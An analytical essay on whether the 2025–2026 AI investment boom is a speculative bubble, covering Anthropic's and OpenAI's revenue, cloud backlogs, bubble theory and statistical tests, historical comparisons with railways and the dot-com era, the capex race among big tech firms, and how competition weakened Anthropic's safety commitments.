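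OpenAI's advantage is its audience, which exceeded 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, though only about one in twenty paid. The rest cost money to serve and bring in little, unless OpenAI can show them advertising or persuade them to subscribe. A believer in ordinary growth can compare them with Facebook's users, who also paid nothing, although OpenAI must pay for computing power to produce every answer, while Facebook can show a page of posts for almost nothing.

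Accounting differences explain some, but not most, of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI. Anthropic sells 48% of its output through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and records those sales at full price, treating the partners' fees as a cost, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If the partners kept 20% of each sale, counting Anthropic's sales OpenAI's way would reduce its third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.3 billion. The partners would have to keep more than 85% to bring it down to OpenAI's $10 billion.

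### Cloud revenue and orders

Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell computing power to thousands of businesses besides the AI laboratories, so their results might seem more reliable evidence for this view. These are their figures for the last quarter of 2025. The backlog is contracted revenue that the company has not yet earned.

| Company | Cloud revenue | Growth over a year | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
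| Microsoft | $51.5 billion | 26% | $625 billion |
| Amazon | $35.6 billion | 24% | $244 billion |
| Google | $17.7 billion | 48% | $240 billion |

Microsoft's figures are broader than Amazon's and Alphabet's because they include subscription office software. Auditors checked Amazon's and Alphabet's full-year accounts for 2025, but Microsoft's December figures were unaudited when it published them because its financial year ends in June.

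The revenue is good evidence of demand, since three profitable companies were growing by 24% or more a year from a very large base. The backlogs are weaker evidence. About 45% of Microsoft's, or some $280 billion, came from OpenAI. That is more than 20 times OpenAI's revenue for 2025, and OpenAI can pay it only if its own sales grow enormously or investors keep funding it. Using Microsoft's backlog as evidence that OpenAI's growth will last is partly circular, because much of the backlog consists of OpenAI's own commitments.

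### The slowdown in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Damodaran blames the slowdown on a shortage of computing capacity, customers moving to cheaper open models and OpenAI's gains in market share. Mowshowitz adds that users disliked several of Anthropic's models and that the summer may be a slow season.

OpenAI's recovery explains less of the slowdown than it seems to. Anthropic had 63% of the two companies' combined revenue in both quarters, and their combined growth slowed from 76% to 48%, so customers were not simply switching from one to the other. Price cuts were also a small factor. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and contractual discounts together reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Without them, its growth would have been about 52%.

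A shortage of capacity would be the best of the explanations for shareholders, because the unmet demand would still be there when new data centres open. Anthropic's willingness to pay so much for short-term computing power is evidence of such a shortage. It would be worse for shareholders if customers were moving to cheaper models, since those customers might never return.

Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but the October run rate suggests that it slowed. The run rate of $6.75 billion a month was about 19% above the monthly average for the third quarter, which suggests growth of roughly 30% a quarter. One month is thin evidence, but even that pace would nearly triple revenue in a year, several times the growth that Damodaran's valuation requires. His valuation would still hold after a much sharper slowdown, as long as growth then stayed near 30% a year for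 a decade.

A fast-growing company looks cheaper when its valuation is compared with its run rate rather than its past revenue. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. Its fully diluted valuation at the offer price was 43 times that revenue but 19 times its October run rate. The second ratio is more useful for a company whose sales have grown this much, but it depends on customers continuing to buy at October's pace, which many have no contractual obligation to do.

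### Dependence on a few customers

Two unnamed customers each supplied about $550 million, or 12%, of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools. Both also offer rival models, so their users can leave Claude by choosing another model from a menu. Many of Anthropic's other large customers have no long-term contract either.

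Anthropic depended less on its largest customers in 2026. Its top five customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months, roughly the share that two had supplied the year before. The number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year on Claude rose from under 100 to 1,900. A company can also be very profitable with revenue this concentrated, as Nvidia was when it got 39% of its revenue from two customers in one quarter of 2025.

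Anthropic's reliance on new models seems harder to fix. PitchBook found that models less than six months old brought in 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. This needn't be a sign of weakness, since Apple also earns most of its phone revenue from recent models. But it means Anthropic must keep paying to train new models, and it could lose customers within months if one disappoints. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion on nine months' sales, much of which it would lose by enforcing its rules well.

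### Customers who spend investors' money

Some of Anthropic's customers are start-ups that pay for Claude with money from venture capital firms. If investors stopped funding them, Anthropic would lose sales just as it became harder for it to raise money. No published breakdown of its revenue shows how large this group is.

If such customers had supplied a quarter of the revenue and all of them had left, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $12.7 billion, still nine times the level of a year earlier. Without any cost cuts, its operating loss would have been about $4.8 billion for the quarter, and it had enough cash to cover losses of that size for years. The business could therefore survive losing these customers, although its share price would probably fall a long way.

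OpenAI is more exposed, because it relies on investors to cover its own losses as well as some of its customers' bills. Its autumn valuation, $1.25 trillion before the new money, was 25 times its run rate, compared with 19 times for Anthropic at its offer price. Judged only as an ordinary business, Anthropic was cheaper, and it was the only one of the two close to profit. By 3 December, Anthropic's shares had risen to 27 times its October run rate, so it was no longer the cheaper of the two.

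Dina reports New Constructs' objection that a $2 trillion valuation would require Anthropic to earn twice Nvidia's profits by 2035. Anthropic's growth so far makes such profits conceivable, but its 8% margin is little evidence for them yet.

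## The view that AI shares are in a speculative bubble

Most people who see a bubble in AI shares accept that the technology works and that its sales are growing quickly, but they think the shares are overpriced. Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the fund manager GMO, wrote in *Valuing AI* (2026) that "sooner or later, the bubble will burst". He expects US share prices to return to their historic level when it does.

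Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings based their case for a bubble on cash flow in a July 2026 post on the blog econjared. The largest cloud companies were on track to spend more than $750 billion on capital expenditure in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Analysts expected the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, meaning the cash left after that spending, to drop to about $4 billion in the third quarter, from an average of $45 billion a quarter since the pandemic. If AI is still unprofitable in five to seven years, Bernstein and Cummings expect investors to lose patience and share prices to fall.

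A company that spends all its profit on data centres has no free cash flow, even if the data centres later pay for themselves. Low free cash flow is therefore not itself a loss, but it leaves the companies with less cash to draw on if the revenue comes late. James Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, thinks it is already late. "At some point, you've got to make money", he said, adding that the industry had moved further from making money over the previous couple of years.

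Michael Burry, who bet against American housing before the 2008 crisis, also doubts the revenue. *Big Short trader Michael Burry’s rising bearish AI positions test China’s stock* (2026) quotes him as writing that "much of current and future demand is not driven by end customers". He thinks most future sales depend on circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. This view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's many large business customers, though some of them may be spending investors' money.

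The profit forecasts behind share prices have also become extreme. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*, reports calculations by Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor. Analysts expected the profits of S&P 500 companies to grow by 20.2% a year over the long term, more than the 18.6% they expected at the 2000 peak. Since 1985, they have predicted average growth of 13% a year, while actual growth has been about 7%. If profits grew by 7% a year instead of 20.2%, they would be 44% below the forecast after five years.

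### Who has changed their mind

Lamont has moved furthest towards the sceptics. He looks for four signs of a bubble, the first three of which he sets out in Acadian Asset Management's *We are Not in an AI Bubble*:

- Prices are unreasonably high by historical norms and expert opinion.
- Unusually many people say that prices are too high but will probably keep rising.
- Companies issue unusually large amounts of new shares.
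- New investors pour money into the market.

In February 2026 he saw every sign of a bubble except companies issuing new shares. According to Fortune (2026), American companies had bought back about $1 trillion of their own stock in a year, and he regards companies as the "smart money" because they sell shares when they think the price is too high. Four of the five largest companies had been reducing their share counts over three years, according to Acadian Asset Management's *Bubble Watch, Part 3*.

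By June Lamont was writing that "the season of chaos is at hand". The spread of individual shares' monthly returns around the average was 15.0% in April and 15.6% in May, about twice the normal level. Only December 1999 and February 2000 had higher readings in data going back to 1995. The memory-chip maker Micron rose 87.8% in May alone. Lamont still did not say whether this was a bubble, because a real change in expected profits could also move prices this much.

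SpaceX and Anthropic have since supplied much of the heavy share issuance that had been missing as a sign of a bubble. This sign remains weak for the market as a whole, because even the record $225 billion of listings that Goldman Sachs forecast for 2026 is less than a quarter of the earlier buybacks. Jay Ritter, an economist who studies listings, told Goldman Sachs (2026) that heavy issuance predicts low returns, but the signal works "about 52% of the time".

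Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, became more impressed by AI but remained uneasy about its price. He set out his doubts in *Is It a Bubble?* in December 2025 and returned to them in *AI Hurtles Ahead* in February, after Claude wrote him a 10,000-word tutorial. Marks (2026) judged that AI's potential was "more likely to be underestimated today than exaggerated". He also expected the rush to build data centres to destroy a lot of capital, as in earlier technology booms, and called start-ups without products "lottery tickets". He noticed that the tutorial cited demand for AI as evidence against a bubble but never discussed whether AI assets were fairly priced.

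IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Sells Nvidia Puts Days After Opening a Long Position* (2026) reports that Burry increased his bets against Nvidia in July but sold his December put options on it in September. He had called the stock "wildly undervalued", according to the headline. He kept his bets against Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power, so he seems to have changed his mind about Nvidia more than about the boom.

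John Higgins, chief markets economist at Capital Economics, told Fortune (2026) in March that the AI share bubble had arguably burst already. He was judging by valuations, which can fall while share prices stay high if profits rise. GMO judges by price alone and defines a bubble as an inflation-adjusted price at least two standard deviations above its long-term trend. In a normal distribution, about one observation in 44 is that high. Because they use different tests, Grantham and Higgins could disagree about whether there is still a bubble even if they accepted the same figures.

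Professional investors seem to fear a bubble less after prices fall. In Bank of America's February survey, fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest unlikely but severe risk to markets. The Irish Times' *AI bubble fears cool but major IPO tests lie ahead* (2026) reports that only 10% did so a month later, when 51% said AI shares were not in a bubble and 38% said they were. Shares in all seven of the largest technology companies had fallen since the start of the year. Investors' worries had also shifted to war and politics, so falling prices may not be the only reason.

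Grantham still sees a bubble but avoids saying when it will end. In May he called the economy's reliance on AI spending "terra incognita" but, unlike in July 2008, did not tell investors to get out, according to Fortune (2026). A month later he said that US shares were worth 235% of GDP and called SpaceX's listing a possible sign of the market's peak (Cabili, 2026, *Jeremy Grantham warns the AI boom has pushed stocks*).

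### How a bubble can form around a technology that works

Edward Miller showed in 1977 how disagreement can raise a share's price when pessimists can't easily bet against it. Suppose there are 20 shares and 100 investors, who can each buy one. Their estimates of what a share is worth are spread evenly from $1 to $100. If pessimists can only decline to buy, the 20 most optimistic investors buy the shares and the price settles near $80, although the average estimate is about $50. If everyone who thought the price too high could borrow and sell a share as easily as others could buy one, the price would be about $40.

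Short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them, is expensive and risky. The seller pays a fee and must later buy the share back at whatever price it has reached, so the possible loss has no limit. A put option, which gives the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date, limits the loss to what the buyer paid for it. But the option loses value as that date approaches, which is why Burry sold his. An investor who correctly expects a share to fall can still lose money if it falls too late.

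Anthropic and SpaceX were hard to short before their listings. Bernstein and Cummings expect public trading to make shorting easier and to bring in more sellers once lock-ups end. Lock-ups bar staff and early investors from selling for a set period, often six months. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson (2003) linked the collapse of internet shares in 2000 partly to the end of many lock-ups. Few of Anthropic's shares trade freely yet, so short sellers can borrow only a small supply.

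Michael Harrison and David Kreps (1978) added that a price can exceed even the most optimistic owner's estimate. For example, two investors might both think a share is worth $100. They know they will interpret next month's news differently, and that one of them will then value the share at $120 and the other at $80, but they don't know which of them will be the optimist. Whoever owns the share will then either value it at $120 or be able to sell it to the other for $120, so both would pay nearly $120 today. The extra $20 is a bubble in the strict sense because it comes entirely from the chance to resell.

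Buyers may also assume that recent gains will continue. Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer (2014) compared several long-running surveys and found that investors expected the highest returns after prices had risen, but the returns that followed tended to be low. Buying on that expectation pushes prices up further, which seems to confirm it. Good news about a new technology can start the process, and the gains then attract people who know little about the technology.

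In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explain how share prices can boom and crash without investors making a mistake. Uncertainty about a company's growth can raise the value of its shares.

- If its payments are certain to grow by 6% a year forever, it is worth 10 ÷ (0.12 − 0.06) = $167.
- If growth is equally likely to be 3% or 9%, it is worth $111 in the first case and $333 in the second, or $222 on average.

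Average growth is the same in both examples, but the uncertainty adds a third to the value, because fast growth adds more than slow growth takes away.

At first, the new technology is a small part of the economy, and its failure would hurt few people. As more companies adopt it, everyone's wages and savings come to depend on its success. Investors can no longer diversify the risk away, so they require a higher return. In the example, a rise in the required return from 12% to 14% would reduce the value of the fast-growing company from $333 to $200. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, share prices rise while good news about the technology has the larger effect, then fall when the higher required return outweighs it. They found patterns consistent with this in American railway shares before 1861 and in internet shares around 2000.

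Investors in the model cannot foresee the fall, because at the start they think widespread adoption is unlikely. The pattern looks inevitable afterwards because historians study the technologies that succeeded. If this model describes AI, share prices could fall sharply because AI had spread through the economy, and people who bought near the top would not have made a mistake.

### Railways in the 1840s and the internet in the 1990s

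Britain's railway mania and the dot-com boom are the usual comparisons for AI. Shareholders lost heavily in both, but people kept using the infrastructure left behind. The railway figures below are rough estimates by economic historians. The price-to-earnings ratios divide the price of the S&P 500 by its average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years, following the economist Robert Shiller.

| Measure | British railways, 1840s | Internet and telecoms, late 1990s | AI, 2026 |
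|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | about 7% of GDP in 1847 | all technology: below today's share of US GDP | all technology: nearly 5% of US GDP |
| Price-to-earnings ratio | no comparable figure | 44.2 in 2000 | 41.0 in July |
| Debt | loans limited to a third of share capital | heavy telecom borrowing; WorldCom failed owing about $41 billion | about $335 billion of AI-linked debt sold by July |
| Investors' losses | railway shares fell by about two thirds, 1845–1850 | Nasdaq Composite fell 78%, 2000–2002 | unknown |

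Bernstein and Cummings supply the two recent investment comparisons and the figure for AI debt. Their 5% covers all technology, not just AI. The largest cloud companies plan to spend $750 billion, some of it abroad. That equals about 2.3% of US GDP, a third of the share that British railway investment reached at its peak. Meketa's *What if AI Is Not a Bubble?* (2026) reports Grantham's claim that AI spending exceeds even the railway cycle as a share of GDP. That can't be right for Britain in the 1840s, though he may have meant American railways.

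The low limit on railway loans understates the debt involved, because investors took on debt themselves. A buyer could put down as little as a tenth of a share's price and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. Someone who paid £2 towards a £20 share doubled their money if the share gained £2. But they still owed £18, and companies demanded these payments just as share prices were falling. Buyers of AI shares today pay the full price at purchase and owe nothing more unless they borrowed the money.

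The leading railways were also profitable. The economic historian Gareth Campbell found in 2012 that railway share prices at the height of the mania were broadly in line with the dividends the companies were then paying. Investors failed to foresee how far competition and new lines would reduce those dividends. This precedent weakens the argument that Nvidia's or Anthropic's current sales rule out a bubble.

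The price-to-earnings ratio of 41 is close to the 2000 peak and above the 32.6 reached in 1929. It is 2.9 standard deviations above its trend, compared with 3.3 in 2000 and 1.8 in 1929, so a two-standard-deviation rule would have missed the 1929 crash.

Profits are now 1.8 standard deviations above trend, compared with less than one in 1929 and 2000. These high profits make today's share prices look better supported than those of 2000, when many internet companies made no profit. But shares could also fall further if the profits turn out to be temporary. If the ratio of share prices to profits dropped from 41 to 25, shares would lose 39% of their value. If underlying profits also fell by a fifth, the loss would be 51%.

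The comparison with the 1990s fails in other ways. Companies with large existing businesses paid for most of the AI construction until recently, whereas many telecom companies borrowed to lay cables before they had customers. Bernstein and Cummings count about half as many listings in the latest five years as in 1995–2000, with each about twice as large on average. They therefore expect fewer companies to list without a credible business and fail within months. However, AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railways and fibre-optic cables, which stayed useful for decades, so later owners could profit from them after the first investors had lost their money.

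### Statistical tests for explosive prices

Some economists look for bubbles in how prices move, without estimating what a company is worth. The part of a share's price that depends only on resale earns nothing, so investors will hold it only if they expect it to grow. If a share costs $50 more than its future profits justify and investors require a 10% annual return, they must expect the excess to be $55 next year. If they see a one-in-five chance that the bubble bursts and the excess disappears, the excess has to reach $68.75 if the bubble survives, because 0.8 × $68.75 = $55. A bubble therefore tends to grow faster and faster until it bursts.

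The usual test starts from a simple equation:

today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + random noise

δ is the autoregressive coefficient. If δ is less than one, the price tends to drift back towards an average. If it equals one, the price follows a random walk, in which past movements don't help predict the next one. If δ is greater than one, the series is explosive, and any rise tends to lead to a larger one. At δ = 1.01 with daily prices, a gap of $1 grows to $2.70 in 100 days.

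Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, applied a version of this test to twelve large technology and chip companies:

1. They estimated δ from the first part of a share's price history.
2. They subtracted one and multiplied the result by the number of days, which gives the test statistic.
3. They added one more day of prices and repeated the calculation, continuing to the end of the data.
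4. They dated the start of a bubble to the point where the statistic rose above a threshold and stayed there for two months.
5. They dated its end to the point where the statistic fell below a second threshold and stayed there for a month.

Older tests assume that volatility is constant. When it rises, a few large gains can look like explosive growth and cause a false alarm. Sarkar and Wells simulated price series with changing volatility and no bubble, then set the first threshold so that about one series in ten would exceed it. For 1,000 days of prices the threshold is about 0.69, so an estimated δ of only 1.0007 is enough to exceed it. For 2022–2026, the older test found a bubble in eleven of the twelve shares, while theirs found one in six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. If none of the twelve were in a bubble, a one-in-ten error rate would produce about one false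 positive.

They found especially strong bubble dynamics in Alphabet, starting in October 2025, and in TSMC, starting in September 2025. Both episodes, and one in Micron, were still under way when their data ended in 2026. Nvidia's episode ran from January to August 2024 in their charts, but from November 2023 to September 2024 in their text. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq index for 2020–2026.

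These results are less certain than the dates suggest. For most of the companies, the range of plausible values for δ included one, so the data could not rule out an ordinary random walk. Only Micron's range was entirely above one.

An explosive episode also need not end in a lasting loss. Nvidia was worth about $3.3 trillion at the peak of its 2024 episode and $4.49 trillion in March 2026, so even someone who bought at that peak had gained about a third. The same test dates the start of the dot-com bubble to April 1995, and the Nasdaq was still well above its level of that month when it hit its low in October 2002. An investor who sold in April 1995 would have missed the boom and received a lower price than one who sold at the bottom of the crash.

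A new technology can make share prices rise explosively without a bubble. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated shares whose dividend growth sped up while a new technology spread and then slowed again. The simulated prices always equalled the value of future dividends. A standard bubble test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of cases, but it did so in 93% to 100%, depending on the price measure.

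The researchers then estimated how share prices had moved with productivity, technology investment and patents before each boom. They subtracted the part of the price that these factors explained and tested whether the remainder was explosive. In the dot-com boom, it was explosive from December 1999 to March 2000, the last months before the crash. It was never explosive in the AI rally of 2020–2025, though Tesla and Apple still showed signs of explosive behaviour when tested individually.

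This adjustment favours the optimists, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. High share prices encourage companies to build data centres and file patents, so subtracting the effect of that investment can remove part of the bubble too. Sceptics think the spending is excessive, but the method counts it as a reason for high prices. The estimated relationship between technology and prices was also unstable in both periods. The dot-com result still holds despite these problems, because the test found a bubble even though it was biased against finding one, whereas the AI result only limits how large a bubble could be.

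Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, propose combining estimates of fair value, tests for explosive prices, measures of hype and new share sales, and checks on whether data centres can pay for themselves. They conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the most risk in privately held model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and the least in profitable chip and infrastructure companies.

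Wang and Chen ran none of these tests themselves, so their verdict is an informed interpretation of other people's work. It also fits poorly with Sarkar and Wells's finding that explosive prices were mostly among chip companies, the group Wang and Chen consider best supported. The most likely explanation is that chip companies' profits were growing explosively too, which a test that uses only prices doesn't measure. Nvidia's revenue reached $81.6 billion in a single quarter of 2026. The companies Wang and Chen consider riskiest are mostly private, and their shares trade too rarely for such a test.

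### Mispricing or a wrong model of value

Every claim that a share is overpriced depends on an estimate of what it should cost. Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, called this the joint-test problem. When a price differs from a model's estimate of fair value, either the market or the model is wrong, and an analyst can't tell which from the gap alone. Anthropic's offer price, for example, was about ten times New Constructs' estimate of its value but almost exactly equal to Damodaran's.

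The problem is worse when investors' required return may have changed, because nobody can observe it directly. Suppose profits will grow by 5% a year forever. If investors require a 10% return, a share is worth 20 times next year's profit. If they accept 8%, perhaps because they want AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs, the share is worth 33 times next year's profit. An analyst who still assumed 10% would conclude that the share was overpriced by two thirds.

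Chen and colleagues face the same difficulty with a different model, because their result depends on technology investment and patents being good measures of fair value. Grantham's rule doesn't require a profit forecast, but it assumes that prices eventually return to their old trend. He accepts that a few of the more than 300 bubbles GMO studied turned out to be permanent changes, including oil after 1970.

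Economists can partly avoid the problem by asking what happened after earlier booms. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) found 40 cases since the 1920s in which an American industry's shares more than doubled within two years and also far outpaced the market. In 21 of them, prices then fell by at least 40% within two years, but average returns after all 40 booms were not unusually low. A similar rise in AI shares would justify expecting roughly even odds of a crash, but not betting confidently on one.

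The clearest evidence of mispricing comes from comparing two prices for the same thing. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, and planned to give its shareholders about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95, so the promised shares were worth about $142, but a 3Com share cost only $82. Buyers were valuing the rest of 3Com, a business with plenty of cash, at about minus $60 a share. Lamont and Richard Thaler, who studied the case in 2003, could conclude that the prices were wrong without forecasting Palm's profits. They found that the gap lasted because Palm shares were hard to borrow and sell short.

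Something similar happened in April 2024 to Destiny Tech100, a listed fund that owned stakes in SpaceX, OpenAI and other private companies. Its shares briefly traded at more than ten times the reported value of its holdings. Those reported values were somewhat out of date, but not by enough to explain the gap. Small investors had almost no other way to buy into the companies, and few of the fund's shares were available to short.

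## The view that competition drives the spending

A few chief executives, not investors, decide how many data centres to build. On the fourth view of the boom, they build because they think falling behind a rival would cost them more than paying for idle chips. This reasoning doesn't require them to be confident of profits or caught up in a mania.

### What the chief executives have said and done

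| Company | Statement | Spending around then | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai, July 2024: underinvesting is the "dramatically greater" risk | $52.5 billion in 2024 | $91 billion in 2025, then $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, September 2025: "the risk is higher on the other side" | $72 billion in 2025 | $135 billion to $145 billion planned for 2026 |
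| OpenAI | Sam Altman, November 2025: too little computing power is "more significant and more likely" than too much | commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years | target of about $600 billion by 2030 |
| Amazon | Andy Jassy, April 2026: "We're not going to be conservative" | $131 billion in 2025 | about $200 billion planned for 2026 |

The quotations come from Asia Business Daily's *Overinvestment Is Better*, Lazarus's *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (2025), CIOL and Quartz (2026). Chief executives who want shareholders to accept heavy spending have a reason to talk this way, so their later actions are better evidence.

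Meta fits this view best. Zuckerberg argued that if superintelligence is possible in three years, a company that has built for five will be "out of position" for what he expects to be the most important technology in history. By comparison, he thought wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would merely be "very unfortunate". In October 2026 he said that Meta had committed $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone could tell him it would work (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*). When he asked Alexandr Wang whether he was sure, Wang replied that it was not clear at all.

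Zuckerberg had also told staff in July that AI agents were not progressing as fast as he had expected. Meta still raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range from $125 billion in the spring to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October. By then its quarterly free cash flow was –$2.1 billion, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The competition view predicts that spending will rise even as expectations fall, although contracts signed earlier would also have made the spending hard to cut.

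Alphabet has gone from funding its spending with profits to raising money from outside. In the third quarter of 2026, its capital expenditure was 121% of the cash its operations generated, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its contracted future spending was $811 billion at the end of June, and its next quarterly filing listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

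OpenAI is the exception, because it lowered its target within months of Altman's statement. The original target was $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year if spread evenly. The new one is $600 billion over the five years to 2030, or $120 billion a year, which is a yearly cut of about a third. Futurism describes the new figure as well under half of the original commitment, but that compares totals for different periods. A company that feared falling behind above all else would not have cut its target at all unless investors had forced it to.

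OpenAI still presents computing capacity to investors as a race. In a memo quoted in Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, it compared its 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 with an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic, and described its position as "materially ahead and widening". Anthropic replied that it took a "disciplined approach", and in the same statement announced its largest compute commitment to date, as Futurism's *Bragging Rights* notes.

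Jassy instead justifies Amazon's spending mainly as ordinary business growth, with some ambition to lead the market. He told shareholders that the company was not spending $200 billion "on a hunch", and Amazon expects to recoup much of the money in 2027 and 2028 from commitments customers have already made, according to The Spokesman-Review.

### A two-company example

Suppose two companies compete for $400 billion of profit over the next ten years, before the cost of new data centres. Each can spend an extra $100 billion on them or hold back. If both make the same choice, they split the $400 billion equally. If only one builds, it gets 90%. The table shows what either company earns after building costs, depending on what each chooses.

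| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | $200 billion | $40 billion |
| **Company builds** | $260 billion | $100 billion |

A company earns $60 billion more by building than by holding back, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore build and end up with $100 billion each, when they could have had $200 billion each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies can't agree to stop, because US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their capacity.

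The result depends on the numbers. Building pays only if it costs less than this:

(leader's share − 50%) × total profit

Here that comes to 40% of $400 billion, or $160 billion. At the same cost and total profit, the leader's share has to exceed 75% for the spending to pay off. If profits arrive evenly over the ten years and the companies return to an equal split once the lead ends, a 90% share has to last more than six years to recover the cost.

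Altman doesn't expect one company to get anything like a 90% share. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* in 2025, he said AI would not be "a winner-take-all market or even close to it". If the leader gets only 60%, a company that builds alone earns $140 billion instead of $200 billion, and holding back is the better choice whether or not its rival builds. On Altman's forecast, this example gives OpenAI no reason to race.

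Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the case for building further because they limit what the leader can charge. This reduces the total profit as well as the leader's share of it. If the total fell to $200 billion, building would not pay even for a company that could take 90%. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. But a company can renew that lead with each new model, and customers seem to pay for the newest ones, which bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. Keeping the lead costs money every year, so the $100 billion would be a recurring expense.

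The example also assumes that building only moves customers from one company to the other. If new data centres let both companies serve people they now turn away, total profit might be $700 billion when both build, and each would earn $250 billion. Both would then earn less if neither built, and their spending would need no special explanation.

So far the chips seem to be in use. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports that customers had committed to more than 75% of the memory maker Micron's shipments for its 2027 financial year, and that Micron could not say when supply would catch up with demand. Duprey also reports Altman's remark on 16 November that many chipmakers each expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. If Altman is right, suppliers are planning to meet the same future demand several times over, and a shortage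 could quickly turn into a glut.

Alphabet and Meta have existing businesses to protect, so they have a reason to build data centres even if no single company comes to dominate AI. If underspending raised by five percentage points the chance that a $4 trillion company would lose half its value, the expected loss would be $100 billion. Spending up to that amount to avoid the risk would be worthwhile even if the new data centres earned nothing.

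Fear of rivals gaining too much power may be another motive besides profit. Altman told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that he worried about a handful of companies or people controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). An executive who distrusts rivals with such power will pay to keep up with them even at a loss. Both motives still depend on a forecast that AI could become very valuable or powerful, but a modest chance of a very large change is enough to motivate the spending.

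### Whether overbuilding is useful anyway

Some executives accept that the industry may build too much but argue that society will benefit regardless. Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that the internet had attracted "a lot of excess investment" but that nobody would now question whether it was profound (Quartz). Zuckerberg made a similar point about railways and fibre-optic cable, whose builders failed but left valuable assets behind.

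Pichai's comparison with the internet doesn't justify overbuilding. The internet was worth having, but it would have been nearly as useful if telecom companies had laid somewhat less cable. To do that, he would have to show that the extra capacity was worth more than what the money could otherwise have bought.

AI data centres also retain less of their value over time than railways or buried cables did. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that one gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment. A $50 billion site might have $35 billion of chips that last five years and $15 billion of buildings, cooling and power equipment that last 25. After five years, it would retain $12 billion of its original value, or 24%.

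The long-lived part of the spending could still matter a great deal. A gas power plant runs for 30 years or more, and one connected to the grid can supply homes and factories if the data centre closes. Turbines at a remote site with no grid connection are much less useful. A glut would also make computing cheap for a few years, which would help universities and start-ups. Any better training methods discovered during the boom would outlast the chips.

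People who live near the sites may not share in these benefits. Altman has conceded that the public dislikes data centres, and states are examining their effects on power, water and local costs more closely (Osmonbekov, 2026). If a utility builds lines for a data centre that then closes, the utility's other customers may have to pay for them. The claim is reasonable for power plants and buildings, but most of the money is spent on chips.

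### What the race does to safety commitments

A laboratory that pauses for safety reasons risks falling behind, as does a company that holds back while its rival builds. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures had not kept pace with them. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. A delay is easier for a company that is ahead, and the new policy kept a promise to delay development if Anthropic judged both that it was leading and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

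Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way. In his summary, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories probably object to different things, since some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

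Anthropic has long defended its strategy by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. That argument is hard to test, because any company in the race could make it, and it justifies keeping up no matter the danger. The accusation of hypocrisy is still easier to support than the claim that Anthropic drops its principles whenever they cost it money. In the same month that it weakened its pause commitment, it lost federal business in a dispute with the military over how its models could be used.

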